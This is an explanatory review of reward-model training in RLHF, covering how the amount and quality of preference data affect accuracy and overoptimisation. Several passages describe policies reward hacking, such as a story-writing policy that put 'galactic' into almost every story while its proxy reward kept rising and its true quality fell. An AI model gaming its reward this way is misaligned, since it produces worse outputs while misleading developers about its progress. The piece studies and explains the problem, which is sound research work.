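# How the amount of reward-model training data affects generalisation and resistance to reward hacking

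## What reward models learn from and how they come to be exploited

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models, the programs that generate text, on tasks where quality depends on human judgement. People judge a sample of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Its scores then replace human judgements during training, because the language model generates more text than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

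A reward model learns from human judgements of a finite sample of responses, but the policy can generate responses unlike any in that sample. The reward model will therefore give some bad responses high scores, and a policy trained to maximise those scores will tend to produce more of them. How much a larger sample helps probably depends on why the scores are wrong.

Learned reward models are used for less of training than they once were. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe automatic checks as now standard, with a program comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. But Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that most tasks have no such rule, so their reward has to come from data. Baldo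 and colleagues work on two of these tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. The main alternative to a learned reward model on such tasks is a written rubric that a second language model applies to each response. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. The objection seems fair, although they are also defending their own method, which is built around a reward model.

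### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models typically learn from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check a recent source. A person preferred the second. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

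To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

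loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

A comparison that the model ranks correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the total loss, while one it ranks wrongly by three points adds about 3.05, so large mistakes account for most of it.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it, and a raw score has no meaning until someone fixes a zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. More importantly, the loss constrains scores only for responses that somebody compared, so scores for all other responses are extrapolations.

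What it extrapolates from is the inside of a language model. Developers usually take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a single output that gives a number. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues write out, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes for the text, and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 such features. A few thousand comparisons would leave many of those weights only loosely determined, which gives a rough first reason to want more. (In practice training usually adjusts the whole network, so the count of weights is far higher and the intuition is only an intuition.)

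The labels are noisy too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that two labellers made the same choice 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A single label is a rough measure of what people prefer, and no reward model could match every label in a fresh set.

### Whole answers and single steps

Stiennon and colleagues used an outcome reward model, which scores only the complete output, in their case a summary. This signal is coarse for a long chain of reasoning, because a solution with an early mistake may still reach the right number, and another may go wrong only at the end. Automatic checks of final answers have the same weakness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that such checks leave room for lucky guesses and invented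 reasoning because they ignore the steps.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, or each action when the policy operates software. It usually learns from labels on single steps rather than from comparisons of whole answers. People can mark each step right or wrong, but this is slow. A faster method uses rollouts. A program stops the solution after the step being labelled, has a policy finish it many times, and records the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the step gets the label 0.75. This label estimates the policy's chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the step is correct.

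### Two ways to optimise against a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

Both move the output away from where it started, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimised policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

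KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and a value of zero means that the policy has not changed. Researchers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues did this to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its responses from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training.

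For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Rank every possible response by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be the position of a response in that ranking. One random draw has a uniformly distributed u. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of the logarithm of that density is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, which means that the selected responses are, on geometric average, about 370 times as probable under best-of-1,000 as under the starting policy. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats to the divergence.

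The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They also gave a simple counterexample to the claim that it is exact. If a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is mostly the case for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

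Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence, measured in nats, than best-of-n for a similar effect on quality. Divergence is therefore useful for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method, but misleading for comparing the two methods.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of how far policies can be optimised against a reward model before their summaries get worse. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and under the heaviest optimisation, higher predicted scores went with worse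 summaries. The researchers thought the likely causes were the reward model's limited capacity and the small number of comparisons it was trained on, which came from a narrow range of summaries.

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward, the score that the policy is maximising, still rises while true quality falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without improving the output, or while making it worse. For example, Baldo and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences between stories. The proxy reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark, which they used to estimate true quality, peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

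The two terms overlap but are not the same. A policy may learn a hack early, while its writing is still improving overall, in which case its benchmark score starts to fall only later.

### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Selecting responses by an imperfect score favours those whose scores are too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less good than their height suggests. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

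Gao and colleagues put a formula to it. Let the proxy reward be the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with proxy reward s, the expected true quality is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Half of any gain in the score is real if noise has the same variance as quality, and 80% is real if noise has a quarter of that variance. The policy then improves less than its score suggests, but it never gets worse, because expected quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues, who used a large fixed reward model in place of human judges, saw quality fall, so noise of this mild kind cannot be the whole explanation.

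*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the score as the sum of quality and error, and finds that the harm depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of quality itself), the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top scores.

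The other explanation, the extremal form, is that optimisation leads to outputs unlike the training data, where the relation the reward model learned no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy lengthens its answers, eventually beyond the length at which the rule was true. They think this form is mainly responsible for the decline they measured. Reward models have shown this bias in practice. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time if the edit had made it shorter, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

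More data should reduce the part of a reward model's error that comes from sampling, because a different sample of comparisons would have produced somewhat different scores. In textbook logistic regression, doubling the sample halves the variance from this source. Suppose the noise in the scores starts with the same variance as quality and comes entirely from sampling. One doubling would then raise the share of a gain in score that reflects better quality from a half to two thirds, and the next would raise it to 80%. Each doubling helps less than the one before. More data does not average out a preference that all the labellers share, such as one for a confident tone.

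The case for more data is weaker for unfamiliar outputs, and it depends on where the data come from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. It recommends comparisons that cover the responses likely to appear after optimisation. A larger sample from the same source adds such responses only slowly. If one response in 10,000 has some odd style, 10,000 comparisons of two responses each contain about two examples, and 100,000 contain about twenty. But reinforcement learning can make that style the policy's normal way of writing.

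### Three quantities that share the name "data size"

The amount of training data may mean the number of judgements that train the reward model, which can be counted in prompts or in comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The 33,000 prompts in that set could therefore represent anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The comparisons from one prompt overlap heavily, so 36 of them are less useful than 36 from different prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, and that keeping each prompt's comparisons in one batch fixed this.

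Reinforcement learning uses a separate set of prompts, which have no human labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 of them. Baldo and colleagues had about 30,000 training samples for their counselling reward model and 10,000 conversations for the policy. Confusing the amount of reward-model data with the amount of policy data leads to wrong conclusions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from an AI judge, has a section headed "Smaller Datasets Reward Hack Faster". The researchers cut the policy's training questions to a random 20% and kept the other settings fixed. Reward on the training questions rose faster, while results on unseen questions got worse. This result is about a policy overfitting to its questions and doesn't show how more judgements would affect a reward model.

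For process reward models, the amount of data can also be counted in rollouts, which are used to label each step. With 10,000 solutions of eight steps each and 16 rollouts per step, there are 1.28 million rollouts but only 80,000 labelled steps. Doubling the rollouts per step makes each label less noisy but adds no new mistakes to the training data, whereas doubling the number of solutions takes the same compute and adds new mistakes without making the labels less noisy.

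## How accuracy on unseen comparisons grows with more preference data

Before anyone optimises a policy against a reward model, developers can test the model on comparisons kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the label favours, and guessing gives 50%. This is an easy test for the reward model, because the responses come from people or from policies that were not optimised against it.

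Noisy labels keep the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%. Suppose a fraction q of labellers prefer the more popular response in a comparison. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a reward model that always picks the popular response matches a new label with probability q. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally contentious, q would be about 0.84, so the maximum accuracy would be about 84%. If the labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the others, the maximum would be 72.6%. Any other mixture falls in between, so a reward model that scores 70% on such labels may gain little from more of them.

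### The first curves

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size directly. They trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries, and tested them on further comparisons from the same collection. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the model about 1.8. A constant gain per doubling means that

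accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(number of comparisons),

with b = 1.1. One more point then costs nearly twice as many comparisons, and five more points cost about 23 times as many. The ceiling must eventually flatten this line. It breaks down at the other end too: Gao and colleagues saw hardly any improvement on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Larger projects found a similar pattern. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2*, and accuracy was still rising when they stopped. But they collected the comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from successive versions of the policy, so the responses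 changed as the dataset grew.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Buying millions of labels is expensive. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead took theirs from StackExchange, question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, they randomly drew two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra vote. This gave them about 15 million comparisons. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, in a single pass over the data, using the same learning rate and batch size for each.

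They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets throughout training. None of the test sets came from StackExchange, so the loss curves show how well the training transfers to other kinds of comparison, which Stiennon and colleagues' slope does not measure. The results varied with the kind of test.

Three of the sets are adversarial. Each comparison pairs a good response with one that reads well but contains a planted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Loss on these sets fell as a power law at all three model sizes.

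Six sets are objective, with one correct and one incorrect response to a question in mathematics, code, science or general knowledge, or to an instruction that a program can check. On these sets, whether more data helped depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on a coding test and on instruction following, but its loss rose on a harder coding test and on graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Separate slopes for data and parameters cannot describe these results.

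On the three subjective sets, more data did not help at any size, and loss levelled off early or rose. The labels in these sets come from visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people vote between two anonymous answers), the trained annotators of the HelpSteer2 set, and GPT-4.

The models' early reliance on answer length explains part of this. Wang and colleagues split their held-out StackExchange comparisons by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. When voters preferred the longer one, the reward model reached 82% accuracy very early in training and stayed there. When they preferred the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and grew roughly with the logarithm of the data. So the model first learned that voters usually prefer longer answers, then gradually learned the exceptions. The correlation between its choices and length fell as data and model size grew, but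 stayed above the correlation in the voters' choices. More data could weaken the shortcut here because the training set contained many comparisons that contradicted it.

A model that relies less on length will score lower on a test whose labellers like long answers, and Wang and colleagues think this is why the subjective curves are flat. To check, they fitted a regression that predicts each label from the differences in score, length and formatting. After controlling for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective sets. More training data still did not help, which they leave as an open question.

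Loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a reward model's choice matches the label 65% of the time. If it scores its preferred response 0.62 points above the other, which is the right degree of confidence for that accuracy, the average loss is 0.65. If the gap grows to three points while the choices stay the same, the loss rises to 1.10, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every response the same score. More training could produce this kind of overconfidence on noisy labels. But the regression also rescales the scores, which should remove most of the effect, and the curves stayed flat. Neither explanation seems complete.

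A selection experiment gives some support to the length explanation. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter policy and used reward models from different stages of training to select the best. The selected responses became shorter with more training data. Whether the extra data appeared to help depended on the AI judge's instructions. On Arena-Hard, where the instructions call for concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where they call only for the best output, results peaked at 0.6 million for the largest reward model.

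Two other observations from the project are harder to interpret. At about 12.6 million comparisons, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. This happened in one run, so it may be an accident of the optimiser. They also report that larger batches helped when they fixed the number of training steps at 256, and conclude that preference modelling benefits from less noisy updates. But raising the batch size from 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons also raised the total seen from 640,000 to about 10 million, so the experiment can't separate the effect of larger batches from the effect of more data.

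### Forum votes as a first stage

Reward models can also be trained on forum votes first and then on a smaller set of purpose-made labels. On each of three public datasets, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one reward model from the ordinary language model and another from the version already trained on forum votes. The table gives accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter models, adjusted for length and formatting. The first two rows are averages over the eight objective tests.

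| Test and starting point | HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons) | UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | RLHFlow (about 800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective tests, ordinary start | 69.7 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Objective tests, after forum votes | 74.9 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, ordinary start | 64.8 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, after forum votes | 66.7 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| Harmlessness, ordinary start | 69.4 | 69.6 | 60.5 |
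| Harmlessness, after forum votes | 70.3 | 68.4 | 60.0 |

The first stage added 5.2 points on the objective tests when the fine-tuning set was small and 0.8 points when it was large. We would expect this if the model learns some of the same things in both stages. A developer with a few thousand good labels gains more from a large, cheap first stage than one who already has 800,000.

The three sets differ in their prompts, responses and labellers as well as in size, so differences in accuracy between the columns can't be attributed to size alone. Accuracy on harmlessness was nine points lower with the largest set than with the smallest, presumably because of what the sets contain.

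### Pre-training without preference labels

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, dispense with preference labels in the first stage. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. A program samples responses to a prompt from a large pool of language models. The reward model then reads the prompt p with a reference response A₁ and a candidate, which is either a second response A₂ from the same language model or a response B₁ from a different one. It learns to give the matching pair the higher score by minimising

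loss = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁)).

In the first stage, the program labels each response according to its source, which requires only computation. In the second stage, human annotators rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. In use, the model scores a response by its similarity to a good reference, which somebody has to supply for every prompt.

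Dou and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the first stage with five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 54 billion tokens (word fragments). With N parameters and compute C, the validation loss was

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342).

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the compute lowers it by 2.3%. Compute grows with both model size and the number of tokens, so the compute exponent doesn't separate their effects. Both fits assume plentiful data and don't predict what happens when data run short. The loss also measures how well a model recognises who wrote a response, which is quite different from predicting human preferences.

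The researchers tested POLAR on a benchmark with several ranked responses per prompt, giving it the top response as a reference and asking it to choose between the second and third. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. The comparison somewhat favours POLAR because the conventional models were not trained to use a reference, although the researchers also tested them with the reference in their prompt and counted the better of each model's two results.

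An ablation by Dou and colleagues makes it harder to credit the accuracy figures to pre-training. When they skipped pre-training and kept only the second stage, the reward models' accuracy on preferences remained competitive. The loss appeared only in reinforcement learning, where policies trained with the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 59.5 on twenty benchmarks if the reward model had skipped pre-training and 62.6 if it had not. The 7-billion-parameter reward model also trained better policies than the 1.8-billion-parameter one, although their accuracy was similar, so held-out accuracy evidently doesn't always show which reward model will train better policies.

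### Equal counts and unequal results

Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites. Average accuracy across five benchmark scores was 71.7% for StackExchange, 62.8% for Quora and 62.3% for Reddit. Closing a nine-point gap would take nearly 300 times as much data at Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 1.1 points per doubling. This comparison is only illustrative, because that rate describes accuracy within one collection.

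Other differences between comparisons mattered surprisingly little. A model trained only on the mathematics board averaged 71.6%, practically the same as one trained on all of StackExchange. Oversampling rare topics among the programming questions changed the average by about a tenth of a point. It also made little difference whether the preferred answer had won by one or two votes or by more than ten. This kind of variety in prompts did not improve accuracy, but all of the comparisons came from one community with one set of habits. Humans also wrote all of the responses, so the result doesn't show whether variety in the policies that write the responses matters.

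Label quality is the most likely reason for the gap between sites. Wang and colleagues credit StackExchange's strict moderation, and a filtering experiment is consistent with this. They used an existing reward model to remove comparisons where it disagreed with the voters. Although this left less data, accuracy improved on every benchmark for Quora and changed little for StackExchange. But the filtering also brings that model's preferences into the data, and these may resemble the benchmarks' preferences.

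Even when all the training data comes from one source, a reward model trained on more of it does not reliably generalise better. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for reward models trained on 40,000 and on 400,000 comparisons from a public collection called Unified-Feedback. All the models start from Gemma-2B-it and are tested on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. With the larger sample, an ordinary reward model's average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.2%, or about 1.1 points per doubling of the data. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points on safety and 13.4 on difficult chat comparisons, but fell by 6.1 on ordinary chat and 6.9 on reasoning.

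Whether more data helped depended heavily on small changes to the training method. With an extra margin term in the loss, average accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.8% as the data grew from 40,000 comparisons to 400,000. With label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, it rose from 61.1% to 72.1%. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which encourages similar scores for neighbouring stages of the same response, scored 75.8% at the smaller size and 75.7% at the larger. With this regularisation, 40,000 comparisons therefore gave higher accuracy than 400,000 without it.

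These figures are also less precise than the decimals suggest. For one method at 40,000 comparisons, Zhou and colleagues list a previously published score of 69.5% and their own reproduction of 73.0%. That 3.5-point difference is about as large as the ordinary reward model's gain from ten times the data.

### Matching the test and transferring beyond it

Accuracy within a distribution and transfer to other tests can move in opposite directions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, then tested each model on seven benchmarks, one of which consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows selected results, with approximate dataset sizes.

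| Training set | Comparisons | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Math-Step-DPO | 10,000 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, smaller release | 55,000 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, larger release | 100,000 | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| Magpie-Air | 100,000 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| AceCodePair | 300,000 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Preference 700K | 700,000 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
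| All sets pooled | all of the above and more | 65.5 | 68.9 |

Training on the larger Chatbot Arena release gave the highest accuracy of any training set on Chatbot Arena votes, 2.3 points above the smaller release. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, its accuracy was slightly lower than the smaller release's, and lower than that of HelpSteer2, which has a fourteenth as many comparisons. Testing only on held-out votes from the same website would have made the extra labels look more broadly useful than they were.

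HelpSteer2 is the usual example of a small, carefully labelled set. Several trained annotators judge each response under written guidelines, and their agreement is checked to control quality. Training on its 7,000 comparisons gave scores about five points below those from the large mixtures. Its successor, HelpSteer3, came much closer, with an average of 68.2%, half a point below the 700,000-comparison set. Careful labelling seems to greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but a carefully labelled set can still be too small.

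Pooling every public set gave 68.9% accuracy, against 69.4% for the best single set. The half-point difference is too small to show that pooling does harm, but adding the other sets to the best one produced no measurable gain on these benchmarks.

### How people and models curated 26 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues responded by re-examining the public data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 sources and used a two-stage procedure to find which labels to trust. Over 99% of the comparisons had prompts or responses written by language models.

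The first stage involves people and starts with about 80,000 comparisons of fairly high quality. Language models describe each comparison's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to decide. Annotators then verify a portion of the comparisons under a detailed protocol. For example, they must use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult language models but must make the decision themselves. The human-verified comparisons form a "gold" set for validation, and those labelled by language models form a "silver" set for training.

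A cycle then repeats eight times:

1. The researchers train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold comparison they look up similar ones in the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model did badly. If p is the probability it gave to the correct choice, they take eight neighbours when p is 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. A comparison that the model got right with p = 0.6 brings in four neighbours, and one with p = 0.9 brings in one.
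3. Several language models label the new comparisons, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and a vote settles the label. These go into the silver set, fresh human labels go into the gold set, and the next round begins.

This stage produced roughly a million comparisons. Because the search follows the reward model's errors, the new data concentrate on cases it finds hard.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human labelling. The researchers train another reward model on all the human-verified data and use it in place of the annotators. One filter passes a comparison if its original label matches the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage, and sends the rest to language models for relabelling. The other keeps a comparison only if its original label matches the new reward model's prediction and either the language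 models' label or the best first-stage model's prediction. The process kept 26 million of the 40 million comparisons. People who checked a random sample agreed with 86% of the labels kept by this filtering.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. This comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final set.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8% on the seven benchmarks. The team's previous reward model, of the same size and family, averaged 69.1%. Much of the gain came on comparisons where the wrong answer has the more attractive formatting. The older model scored 49.3% on these, slightly below chance, and the new one scored 86.5%.

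### What the ablations attribute to curation

The gain might also have come from the size of the set, which has 26 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version with 16 million. They measured accuracy at each step of the pipeline with and without curation, adding the same raw data in both cases. Without curation, average accuracy rose from 70.0% at the start to 72.2% after the eighth round, and a further 12 million comparisons in the second stage did not improve on the initial model. With filtering, it rose from 71.0% to 79.0% over the eight rounds. It reached 83.0% when the researchers also reversed the labels of rejected comparisons and added them to the filtered data. The filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered ones at every step.

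A reward model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of that early version, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added the rest, so quantity still mattered once the labels were good. More data probably helps if the additional labels are about as reliable as the existing ones.

The final experimental model, trained on the 26 million comparisons and on reversed comparisons from the discarded 14 million, averaged 88.6%, nearly three points more than the main model. It seems that many of the discarded labels were systematically wrong, since reversing random labels would not have helped. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the reversed label 92% of the time. But the result deserves some caution because the researchers did not verify the discarded pool as a whole, and they acknowledge that it may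 contain unrepresentative judgements.

Other ablations compare kinds of curation. In the first round, labels from language models alone improved the average by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Over all eight rounds, the pipeline with language models and a reward model but no human guidance reached only about 74%. Most of the labels came from machines in either case, so the human labels helped mostly by guiding the machine labelling.

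One experiment varied the quality of the labels while keeping the data similar. The same annotators worked on three subsets with the same mix of task types, objectivity and controversy. Before the annotation, reward models trained on the three subsets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the starting model's score from 71.0% to 71.4%, a gain smaller than that spread. The score rose to 72.1% when they also saw the machine-written descriptions, and to 74.2% when they followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools. Much of the benefit of human labels therefore depended on giving annotators the means to find out which response was right.

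The benchmarks may favour this kind of labelling, because both the labelling process and most benchmarks focus on clear cases. About three quarters of the comparisons in the set have a fairly objective answer. The researchers told annotators to begin with objective and uncontroversial comparisons, and discarded any on which an annotator couldn't decide. In a separate test against human judgement, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%, but the team ran this test on its own internal set of comparisons.

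The choice of starting language model still mattered a good deal after this work on the data. With the same 26 million comparisons, Qwen3 models averaged 70.9% at 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3% at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model of the same size.

A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of high scores on others. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models, those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer tests than those scoring about 80%. Sixteen of the top twenty had the same underlying model or very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress on RewardBench came from variations on one approach.

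## What happens under optimisation when only the dataset size changes

To see what more data does under optimisation, which held-out accuracy doesn't show, researchers need several reward models that differ only in the number of comparisons, a policy optimised against each one, and a measure of true quality at many points during optimisation. Measuring quality is the expensive part, because quality changes so little between stages that people would have to judge a great many responses at every stage, for every reward model. Gao and colleagues used another reward model in place of human judges, and later experiments on dataset size have copied their design.

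### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which was trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They call it the gold model. They used their policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, to generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, and labelled the response that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised the policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

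Labels made this way contain no noise, because the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as the better one, however small the difference. The researchers also tried sampling the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this made the results noisier. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average is zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means an improvement of half a standard deviation over the starting policy.

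One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled n responses from the policy and picked the one that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest. At n = 10 this was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30 it was a response about stirring liquids, with a gold score of −0.15. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

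Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model's scores for this riddle are doubtful. Averages over many prompts are much smoother than single cases, but "gold reward" is still one particular model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a proxy's errors may do less harm here than they would with human judges.

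### Two formulas for the gold reward

The main result is a pair of formulas for how gold reward changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The researchers estimate α and β separately for each proxy by fitting the curve to the measured gold rewards. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate at which gold reward rises, and β determines how quickly the rise turns into a fall. In reinforcement learning the penalty grows with log d instead of d, so the fall is more gradual.

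Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, which would normally be a reason to doubt them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation. Alternatives without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

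The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so its peak is easy to find. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero when

d = α / 2β.

The divergence at the peak is the square of this, α²/4β². Putting the distance back into the formula gives the gold reward at the peak:

R = α² / 4β.

The maximum occurs at a distance of α/2β, although one caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score. Gold reward returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence, and beyond that point the selected responses are worse than unselected ones.

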